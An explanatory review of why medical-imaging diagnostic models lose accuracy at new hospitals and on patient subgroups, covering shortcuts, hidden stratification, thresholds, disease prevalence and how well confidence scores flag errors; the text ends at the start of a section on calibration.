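# Why diagnostic machine learning models fail on unfamiliar cases and cannot be relied on to report it

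## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to fail outside its training data?

A diagnostic machine learning model is a computer program that takes patient data, such as a chest X-ray or blood results, and estimates how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Developers collect cases with a diagnosis already on record, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those diagnoses. By late 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 691 medical devices that use such methods, most of them for radiology, according to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*.

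A diagnostic model's training distribution is the particular mix of patients, disease, equipment and labelling practice in its training data. The model fails outside its training data when it gives wrong answers on cases that differ from this mix. Tests at the hospital that supplied the training data will often miss these failures, and a wrong answer may look no different from a correct one.

### From labelled images to a flag

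Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, built an ordinary classifier that can serve as an example. They started from a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from 30,805 patients at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each image has labels for 14 findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and oedema (fluid in the lungs). Software produced these labels by searching the written radiology reports, which takes little effort but leads to predictable errors. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report from a Boston hospital in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the radiograph as pneumonia.

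Chapagai and colleagues split the NIH radiographs into three groups, keeping all of each patient's images in the same group. They used 76,491 images for training and 13,795 for tuning (the validation set), and held back 21,834 for a final test. Their main model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable weights. It computes a score *z* for each finding and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares these numbers with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

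The resulting number is usually read as a probability. To turn it into a yes or a no, someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the output counts as a positive finding, or flag. For each finding, Chapagai and colleagues chose the threshold with the best statistical balance between missed findings and false alarms on the validation images. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to choosing thresholds by statistical formula. They want the threshold to be based on the harm each kind of mistake does. A threshold of 10% for cancer, for instance, means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for every cancer operated on.

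### The basic measures

Van Calster and colleagues use the real example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. At the 10% threshold, it sorted 894 women as follows.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, and lowering it does the reverse.

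The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, even if her cancer was obvious.

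Checking calibration would reveal this. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% chance of disease turn out to have it. ADNEX ranked the women well by risk, but its probabilities were too low, and 23% more tumours were malignant than they implied.

### Why the home test says little about the next hospital

The classifier of Chapagai and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.847 on the held-out NIH radiographs. The model had not seen these images before, but they came from the same institution and patient population as its training images, and the same software had labelled both sets, with some mistakes. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that developers routinely assume such a test represents later clinical use, and that this assumption often fails. They add that clinical cases arrive without true labels,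 which makes a fall in performance difficult or impossible to measure.

The remedy is external validation, which means testing the finished model on labelled cases from a hospital or period that supplied none of its training data. Chapagai and colleagues tested their model on 720 radiographs from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The model still ranked patients well. Averaged over the findings each site shared with the NIH, AUROC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because radiologists had labelled those images more carefully. However, sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where the model flagged only one of the 121 patients who had it. The AUROC for oedema at Stanford was still about 0.83, so patients with oedema still tended to score higher than patients without it, but almost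 all those with oedema scored below a threshold that had been set elsewhere.

Thresholds can also flag too many healthy people. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four hospital collections and tested each on the other three with thresholds unchanged. In most of these pairings the models caught nearly every case of disease but also flagged a great many healthy people. This can happen even within the same country and with the same research team. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set a threshold for Google's mammography system on British data from 2016 and ran the system silently at two London screening services in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUROC was 0.98 in both periods,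 but the team had to reset the threshold.

How much ranking ability a model loses is less settled. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks, trained on NIH images, scored 0.921 on NIH images but 0.516 on Stanford images, close to guessing. Chapagai and colleagues tested a smaller network of the same family on the same pair of hospitals, and it still scored 0.824 outside its training hospital. Bad labels at Stanford can't fully explain the drop to 0.516, because a network that Rafferty and Rajan trained on those labels scored 0.848 on them. The two teams prepared their images and labels differently, which may account for much of the gap between their results, but neither team tested this.

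### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases the model is used on. If X is the input (the image) and Y is the label (the diagnosis), the training data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), and a shift is a change in any part of it. Castro and colleagues sort the shifts in medical imaging into five types by cause, but four broader types are enough for most purposes.

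Sometimes the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the probability of the diagnosis given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this covariate shift and names scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common sources. In the mammography study, for example, Google's system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one from the same manufacturer.

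Disease frequency, P(Y), can change by itself. Oedema was present in 2% of the NIH test radiographs, 17% of the Stanford ones and none of those from Hanoi. A change in frequency alone does not affect sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated only among people with the disease or only among people without it. It does change the proportion of flagged people who have the disease, and it makes the model's predicted probabilities miscalibrated. Of the 578 women whom ADNEX flagged, 414 (72%) had cancer. In a clinic where 10% of tumours were malignant instead of 49%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 95 correct flags and 321 false ones per 1,000 women, so only 23% of flagged women would have cancer.

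A third possibility is that the same image would get a different label at a different hospital. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, show how easily this happens when they convert the labels in seven collections to yes or no. They count a "borderline" heart from their own hospital in Aachen as enlarged, but an "uncertain" one from Stanford as not enlarged. Both choices are defensible, but a model trained on one convention will appear to make errors under the other. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argued that changes in labels, rather than in images, kept models from transferring between X-ray collections. Disease can also look different in a new population, which changes the relation between image and diagnosis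 even if labelling practice stays the same.

Finally, a patient may have a disease that the training data did not contain. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained a model on images of healthy chests and three diseases, excluding every image that showed any of six others, including collapsed lung and fracture. When one of the six appeared alone, the model tended to answer "no disease", as it had no output for the correct diagnosis. Its ranking performance was only slightly worse (by 0.028 AUROC) than that of a model that had seen the six diseases without their names, but a patient whose collapsed lung was missed could still be harmed.

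A new disease may also cause a model to give too many warnings. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan turned off these alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a change in the mix of patients as a possible cause, but notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward.

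Real moves between hospitals tend to combine several of these changes. At Stanford, oedema was more frequent, a panel of radiologists labelled the images instead of label-mining software, and 84% of radiographs with a recorded view were taken from front to back, against 38% at the NIH. As explained above, the change in frequency alone cannot have caused the collapse in sensitivity, so the images or the labels must have played a part. Knowing what changed matters for repairing a model, because rescaling its probabilities often fixes a change in disease frequency. If the inputs changed instead, the same correction may make matters drastically worse, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024).

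### Systematic failures and silent failures

If a model misses 5% of cancers and the missed cancers have nothing in common, each patient with cancer has about a 5% risk of being missed. A systematic failure is an error rate much higher in one case category than overall. A case category is a group of cases that share a clinically meaningful property, such as a disease subtype, an earlier treatment or a scanner model. When a model fails systematically, its overall error rate overstates the risk for most patients and greatly understates it for the few in that category.

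In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) report a clear case from a Swiss screening programme. They applied a commercial model to 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine, using the same threshold for all three. The model missed 16 (14%) of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It missed 12 of the 33 imaged on Philips machines (36%) and 4 of the 82 imaged on Siemens or GE machines (5%). These numbers are small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. An executive at the model's manufacturer told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

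Failures also differ in whether anything warns of them. An open failure comes with a warning, such as a low confidence score that sends the case to a doctor. In a silent failure, the model is wrong but appears as sure as when it is right. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines a silent failure as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. The failures on the Philips cancers were silent at least in the everyday sense, because a low cancer score is as reassuring on a Philips image as on any other.

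Good calibration does not rule this out, as Bungert and colleagues stress. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 95% chance of disease, five of them are healthy, but their scores are the same as everyone else's. A model can also appear well calibrated over all patients because opposite errors in different categories cancel out. Calibration for every combination of patient characteristics would prevent that, but Van Calster and colleagues consider it unachievable in practice.

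### What a model can output about its own reliability

A model's self-report is any output about its own reliability. The most common form is a confidence score, a number computed from the model's output or internal state that should be higher when the prediction is correct. Often the score is just the predicted probability or its distance from the decision threshold, so a pneumonia probability far above the threshold counts as more confident than one barely above it.

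Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that do not come from the training distribution. These are not always the inputs a model gets wrong, because it may correctly read an image from an unfamiliar scanner and misread a typical one.

Language models, which produce their answers word by word, can express confidence in a third form, as a sentence such as "I am 90% certain that this is pneumonia". A confidence score comes from a fixed calculation on the model's internal numbers. The 90% in the sentence is generated as text, like the word "pneumonia", and is not guaranteed to match any such calculation.

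Self-reports of all these kinds usually accompany a single case and are meant to help someone judge whether that prediction is wrong. Separating right predictions from wrong ones without the true labels is called failure detection. Whether there is a kind of case that the model always gets wrong is a separate question about a group, and answering one question does not answer the other. Someone who knows that the Swiss model does badly on Philips machines still cannot say which Philips mammograms it has misread, since it caught 21 of the 33 cancers there. A perfect detector of single errors would have listed the 16 cancers the model missed, but to see that 12 of them came from Philips machines, someone would still have had to think that the make of machine might matter and sort the list by it.

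## Why do accurate models fail at some hospitals and on some kinds of patient?

A model can do badly on mammograms from Philips machines even if its developers made no mistake in training it. Training lowers the average error on the training cases, but a model with a low average error may still rely on a feature that accompanies the disease only in those cases, or do badly on a category of patient too small to affect the average. Even without these problems, an operating threshold that works in one clinic may produce mostly false alarms in another.

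### Shortcuts

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and staff mark those images with the word "PORTABLE" in one corner. These patients have pneumonia more often than others, so the word predicts the label "pneumonia". In training, a weight that responds to white patches in the lung brings the model's outputs closer to the labels, but so does a weight that responds to the word, and the training procedure does not distinguish between them. The model may even rely more on the word, because crisp letters in a fixed place are easier to detect than faint patches that vary between patients.

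The word is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Testing the model on held-out images from the same hospital will not reveal the shortcut, because the word is associated with pneumonia there too. The model starts to fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone or for no one.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gave an early demonstration that a model can be less accurate at hospitals it wasn't trained on. They gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a model on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931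 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The drop matters less than the same model's separate scores at the two home hospitals, which were 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The model could do better on the two groups together than on either alone because the AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections and only 20% of those without pneumonia, so nearly three-quarters of these pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can get all of those pairs right by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861.

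To use this rule, a network has to identify which hospital an image came from. One trained to do this was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The small letters that mark the left or right side of the body were among the most useful clues. Networks could also identify which department of Mount Sinai had taken an image.

A network can recognise the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia model did so. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. In the balanced group, both hospitals had a rate of 5%. In the others, the rate was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, or 9.9% and 0.1%. Models trained on groups with a roughly tenfold difference beat the balanced model on new images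 from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study because, as Zech and colleagues acknowledge, other differences between the hospitals may have played a part in the natural data.

Early COVID-19 models were an extreme case, because developers often took the COVID-19 radiographs from one collection and the rest from another. Any trace of an image's origin then almost perfectly predicted its label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that such models were very accurate on held-out images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals.

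Traces of where images came from are still widespread in the public collections. Rafferty and Rajan trained a classifier to identify the source of a chest radiograph, and it distinguished four large collections almost perfectly. They also warn that medical devices can act as proxies for disease. Breathing tubes and drains are common in images from intensive care, where they accompany severe illness, and a pacemaker can indicate chronic heart disease. Microscope images of cancer tissue have a similar problem, according to *Krankenhaus-Fingerabdruck bringt KI zur Fehldiagnose bei Krebsgewebe*, a German news report on a study of the "fingerprints" hospitals leave on tissue samples.

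### Two machines of the same model

Using the same equipment everywhere may not prevent such traces. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested this in photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. They had calf images from 295 people, taken on two machines of the same commercial model. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

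One of the two machines had four broken sensors, and in the other every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. After the team corrected these and other artefacts, the images from the two machines looked much more alike, but a network could still identify the machine every time (AUROC 1.0). Given a patch of only 3 by 3 millimetres, it scored 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77 on whole images.

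Bender and colleagues then varied how strongly the machine was associated with the disease in the training data. They measured this with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if there is no association and 1 or −1 if the diagnosis can be determined from the machine alone. If the two machines imaged equal numbers of people and half of all the people were ill, a coefficient of 0.5 would mean that 75% of the people on one machine and 25% on the other had the disease.

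When machine and diagnosis were not associated in the training data, the disease model did about equally well on both machines. When the coefficient was −0.5, it did well on test data with the same imbalance or a stronger one, and steadily worse as the imbalance shrank and reversed. It tended to classify people imaged on one machine as ill and people imaged on the other as healthy. When machine and diagnosis coincided completely, its predictions depended on the machine alone, and heat maps showed that the image regions that most affected them had shifted towards areas above the skin, where there is no tissue.

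Bias was already visible at 0.25, which is more worrying. In the same equal-sized example, that is about 62% ill on one machine and 38% on the other. A small study could easily have such a difference by chance, or because one clinic sees sicker patients. However, the two machines were different versions of the model, so machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

Leaving out some patients so that illness was equally common on both machines removed the bias, but it also made the training set smaller. The network's early layers still carried information about the machine, but this no longer had much effect on the diagnosis. To balance the data this way, a developer needs a record of which machine took each image and a reason to check it.

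### Patients hidden in the average

A model can also fail a group of patients without using any shortcut. Suppose 1,000 people have cancer, 900 of a common type and 100 of a rare one. A model that finds 95% of the common cancers (855) and 40% of the rare ones (40) has an overall sensitivity of 89.5%, which looks good. If it missed every rare cancer, its sensitivity would still be 85.5%.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of patients. At a specialist hospital where half the cancers are of the rare type, the same model would find only 67.5% of all cancers. Staff there might conclude that the model does not work on their scanner or their population, even though it finds the same share of each type of cancer as before.

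The same arithmetic applies during training. If rare cancers make up a tenth of the positive cases in the training data too, doing better on them lowers the average error only a little. If they are also hard to see, the algorithm can reduce the error more by getting better at detecting the common ones.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. If the test images are labelled only "lung cancer", researchers cannot tell from the results that a model misses one of these kinds. The paper describes three ways to measure the effect, all of which require extra labels only for the test images and not for the huge training set.

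The most direct method, called schema completion, is to write down the categories in advance and have an expert label them. One test of it used a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model found 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures were only 13% of the total. These numbers are small, but both differences from the overall rate were statistically significant.

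They also used it on MURA, a public collection of arm and hand X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". They trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The network did very well on images with metal hardware such as screws and plates, which are hard to overlook, but poorly on degenerative joint disease.

An expert can also look for a pattern in a model's mistakes, a method that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call error auditing. In their study, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a model that Zech had trained on the NIH chest radiographs. Many of the cases of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) that the model missed showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in about 80% of them.

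| Test images | Measure | Overall | In particular categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Sensitivity | 0.981 | Cervical 0.911, subtle 0.900 |
| MURA, abnormal | AUROC | 0.91 | Metal hardware 0.98, degenerative joint disease 0.76 |
| NIH chest, pneumothorax | AUROC | 0.87 | With drain 0.94, without drain 0.77 |

The pneumothorax result is the most serious of these. The model is supposed to find patients without a drain, who may be in danger, because those with one have already been diagnosed and are being treated. The overall AUROC of 0.87 matched earlier published results for this kind of model, so it would not have alerted a hospital or a regulator to the problem. The model's flags were also correct less often for patients without a drain (60%) than for patients with one (90%).

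The drain looks like a shortcut, since it is a sign of treatment and much easier to see than a thin rim of air, but it may not explain the whole gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that images with drains were also more numerous and more accurately labeled, and their comparison does not separate these causes.

Their third method uses software to find the groups. They clustered the test images by the numbers inside the network, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA, hardware and joint disease were about as common in one cluster as in the other, so the method would have found nothing useful there.

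Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use these cases to identify four conditions under which a model tends to do badly on a category. The category may be rare, its labels may be inaccurate, its visible signs may be subtle, or it may lack a feature that goes with the label in most other cases, as a pneumothorax without a drain does. A model can do badly on a common category too, although rarity is the condition people usually think of. Degenerative joint disease was the largest of the abnormal categories they examined in MURA, at 43%, and had the worst result. The original labels had marked only 60% of these images as abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. The patients probably came to little harm, since joint wear is seldom urgent.

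Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the differences in performance at up to 20%, and *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that they can exceed 20%. These figures mix different measures of performance. In the pneumothorax case, for instance, the gap between patients with and without drains was 17 points in AUROC but 30 points in the share of flags that were correct.

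It can be hard to tell which property of a group causes the errors, because the properties overlap. Women with dense breasts, for example, may differ in age from other women and be more likely to have some kinds of abnormality. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a model that classified small regions of mammograms. Even after allowing for breast density, race and age, it found that the model was more likely to miss an abnormality that showed architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms. An audit by race and density alone would therefore have overlooked the kind of abnormality that the model was more likely to miss.

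### A model that passed the pneumothorax test

Hidden stratification is not inevitable. Seah, Tang and colleagues looked for it in Annalise CXR, a commercial model, and did not find it (*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, 2021). Seah's contact address is at annalise.ai, the company that developed the model. Oakden-Rayner is a co-author.

The test set contained 2,557 chest X-ray examinations, some from Australian private practice and the rest from a Boston hospital's public collection. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled each examination. They could also see the patient's later images and reports of CT scans, which show a pneumothorax more clearly. The model's AUROC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, in which trapped air pushes the heart and nearby structures to one side.

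Seah and colleagues then repeated the calculation for patients without a drain, without fractures, without air under the skin, and who were not upright. They considered a fall in AUROC of more than 0.05 clinically important, and could rule out a fall of that size in all eight comparisons (four groups and two types of pneumothorax). The NIH model's AUROC was 0.10 lower for patients without a drain than overall, so an effect that large would have shown up.

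The study's test patients came from the same population as its training patients, so it does not show how the model would do at a new hospital. There were only 49 cases of tension pneumothorax, and the model did slightly better in two of the groups than it did overall, which Seah and colleagues think may be due to chance, given the small numbers.

They attribute the good result to the company having trained the model on labels for 124 findings, including drains and fractures. A model trained to report the drain and the pneumothorax separately benefits less from treating one as evidence of the other. AUROC fell most, though still within the limit, in patients who were not upright, and posture was the only one of the four properties without a label in training. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. Training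 the same network with and without the extra labels would test the explanation directly. This model is the main counterexample to hidden stratification, but its developers had labelled most of the relevant categories before they trained it.

### How much of the score comes from the patient's history

A drain is visible evidence of something doctors already know. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) tested more generally how well models perform when doctors' prior knowledge doesn't help. For patients who had been admitted to a Boston hospital before, they trained text classifiers to predict the findings on a new chest X-ray from earlier discharge summaries, without using the X-ray itself. The classifiers still had an AUROC of 0.712 for pneumothorax, 0.745 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.751 for oedema,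 though only 0.592 for pneumonia.

Wang and colleagues then paired each X-ray that showed a finding with one that did not, choosing pairs whose patient histories made the finding about equally likely, so that inferring the history from the image would not help a model. An ordinary image model's AUROC fell significantly for all 13 findings they examined, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for effusion.

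The model may have been inferring the patient's history from the image. Wang and colleagues cite a precedent, an earlier hip-fracture model that did no better than chance once researchers had controlled for factors such as the type and manufacturer of the scanner. But the pairing also makes the images themselves harder to classify. Because few patients have any given finding, it keeps nearly all of them and selects, from the many without the finding, those whose history suggests they might have it. Someone with a long record of lung disease may have an X-ray that looks abnormal even without a pneumothorax.

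A second analysis kept all the X-rays but gave more weight to those whose diagnosis was surprising given the patient's history, so that history and diagnosis were no longer associated across the test set. Performance again fell for all 13 findings, but by less, and the fall was statistically significant for only six. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither explanation can be ruled out. The smaller fall suggests that difficult negative cases account for much of the drop in the paired test.

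Whatever the cause, the published AUROC overstates how well the model performs on patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease. For oedema, the AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients whose history put them at lowest risk and 0.812 in the quarter at highest risk. A doctor who wants help with a difficult case is more likely to be seeing a patient from the highest-risk quarter.

### Thresholds and disease frequency

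A model that uses no shortcuts, has no weak categories, and has 90% sensitivity and specificity everywhere can still become nearly useless as an alarm. Here are its results for 1,000 patients in each of two clinics, where 20% and 2% of patients have the disease.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
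| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |

Healthy patients are so numerous in the second clinic that 10% of them far outnumber 90% of the sick. In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the disease, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

A doctor who trusts a flag would usually be right in the first clinic but wrong five times out of six in the second.

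The model's probabilities also become wrong. Suppose they are well calibrated in the first clinic, and the model gives a patient there a 50% probability of disease, or odds of 1 to 1. The odds of disease before the test are 0.25 in the first clinic (20% to 80%) and about 0.02 in the second (2% to 98%), which is roughly 12 times lower. A patient in the second clinic with an identical image therefore has odds of about 1 to 12, or a probability of about 8%. The model would still output 50%, because the image is the same. To keep flagging only patients who are at least 50% likely to have the disease, the second clinic would need to raise the threshold to about 92%. The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing how common the disease is in both clinics, and it assumes that the disease looks the same in both.

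Test sets often contain far more disease than a clinic does, because developers need enough positive cases to measure sensitivity. In *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening*, 48.8% of the test set had the condition the software was meant to detect, considerably more than in real screening. About 90% of the flags from the imaginary model above would be right in such a test set, but a much smaller share would be right in a screening programme.

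Disease rates can differ even more between real hospitals than between the two imaginary clinics. In a study by Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. They tested models trained at one hospital on patients from the other and measured the calibration slope, which is 1 if observed risk rises in step with predicted risk. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai patients. The difference in pneumonia rates may well explain much of this miscalibration.

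A new scanner or a new way of processing images can shift everyone's scores, so thresholds can fail even when disease frequency stays the same. The oedema patients at Stanford scored too low for the threshold of Chapagai and colleagues. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks, trained at the NIH and tested on a Spanish collection, produced scores that were too high for its original thresholds. Averaged over six labels, its AUROC fell only from 0.914 to 0.882, but its specificity at those thresholds fell from 0.755 to 0.175.

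A single threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups within one hospital. In the Boston data of Wang and colleagues, patients with a high-risk history tended to get higher scores whether or not they had the finding. With one threshold for everyone, the model caught a larger share of the patients with the finding in this group, but it also raised more false alarms. It caught a smaller share among low-risk patients, even though it was better in that group at ranking patients with the finding above those without it.

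### When accuracy does carry over

Some models show no clear loss of accuracy at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between home and outside performance and found no significant drop in two of them, both tests in Indiana. The model trained only at the NIH scored 0.750 at home and 0.725 in Indiana, and the one trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 at home and 0.756 in Indiana. These results are limited evidence because the Indiana collection had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which includes both a serious loss and a gain.

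Models can score much higher on an easier task. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* describes a model with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.984 in a second group of patients. But the model only had to tell X-rays showing pneumonia from normal ones, and in a real hospital many patients without pneumonia have other lung problems.

Rafferty and Rajan's results are more informative because they tested the same networks in several places. Of the seven networks trained on NIH images, four came within 0.04 of their home AUROC on the Spanish collection or slightly exceeded it. On the Stanford images, the same four scored between 0.510 and 0.538, hardly better than guessing. A developer who had tested only on the Spanish images would have had good reason to say that these four could rank patients at a new hospital.

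## Does a model's confidence score warn of its errors?

A confidence score warns of some errors. In most tests, a model's wrong predictions have lower scores on average than its right ones, so a hospital that rechecks low-scoring cases will find more mistakes than one that rechecks cases at random. The hospital can choose these cases without labels. But many wrong predictions score as high as right ones. This can happen throughout a category of patients, and the hospital can't detect it from the scores alone.

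### How the scores work

A network that chooses among several diagnoses first computes a raw number, or logit, for each. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The simplest confidence score is the highest of these probabilities.

Two other scores use the same outputs. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures how spread out the probability is over the diagnoses. It is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely, so low entropy means high confidence.

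These scores can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% for one patient, and 60%, 20% and 20% for another. The highest probability is 60% for both. Entropy is lower for the first patient (0.67 against 0.95), because one diagnosis has a probability of zero, but the margin is larger for the second patient (1.10 against 0.41), because the next most likely diagnosis has a probability of only 20%.

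For a yes-or-no finding, all three scores rank patients in the same order if the operating threshold is 50%. With other thresholds, the highest probability can mislead. If the threshold is 20% and a patient scores 30%, the model flags the patient even though the highest probability is the 70% for "no disease". Chapagai and colleagues therefore converted the patient's probability and the threshold to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and measured the distance between them.

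Other scores need extra computation. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, and disagreement among them suggests that a prediction is doubtful. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by switching off random parts of it and repeating the calculation. Another method is to alter the image slightly and measure how much the output changes. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, compared the probabilities for a radiograph and its mirror image. Some scores, like many novelty alarms, measure how far a case lies from the training cases in the network's internal representation.

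### Ranking errors

Suppose a model makes five predictions that, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. A hospital could accept only the most confident predictions and give the rest to a doctor. Coverage is the share of predictions the hospital accepts, and risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
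| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it is the average risk over all levels of coverage, here about 20%. If both errors had been at the bottom of the list, the area would have been 13%, the lowest possible for a model that gets two out of five cases wrong.

The AUROC can also measure how well confidence scores detect errors. It is then the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, the correct prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

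Researchers disagree about which measure to use. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer the AUROC, because a more accurate model has a lower risk-coverage curve even if its confidence scores are no better at finding errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve, because some methods change the model as well as the score. A method that makes the model worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which would raise the AUROC. Both objections are sound, so it helps to know which measure a study used.

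### Calibration is an average

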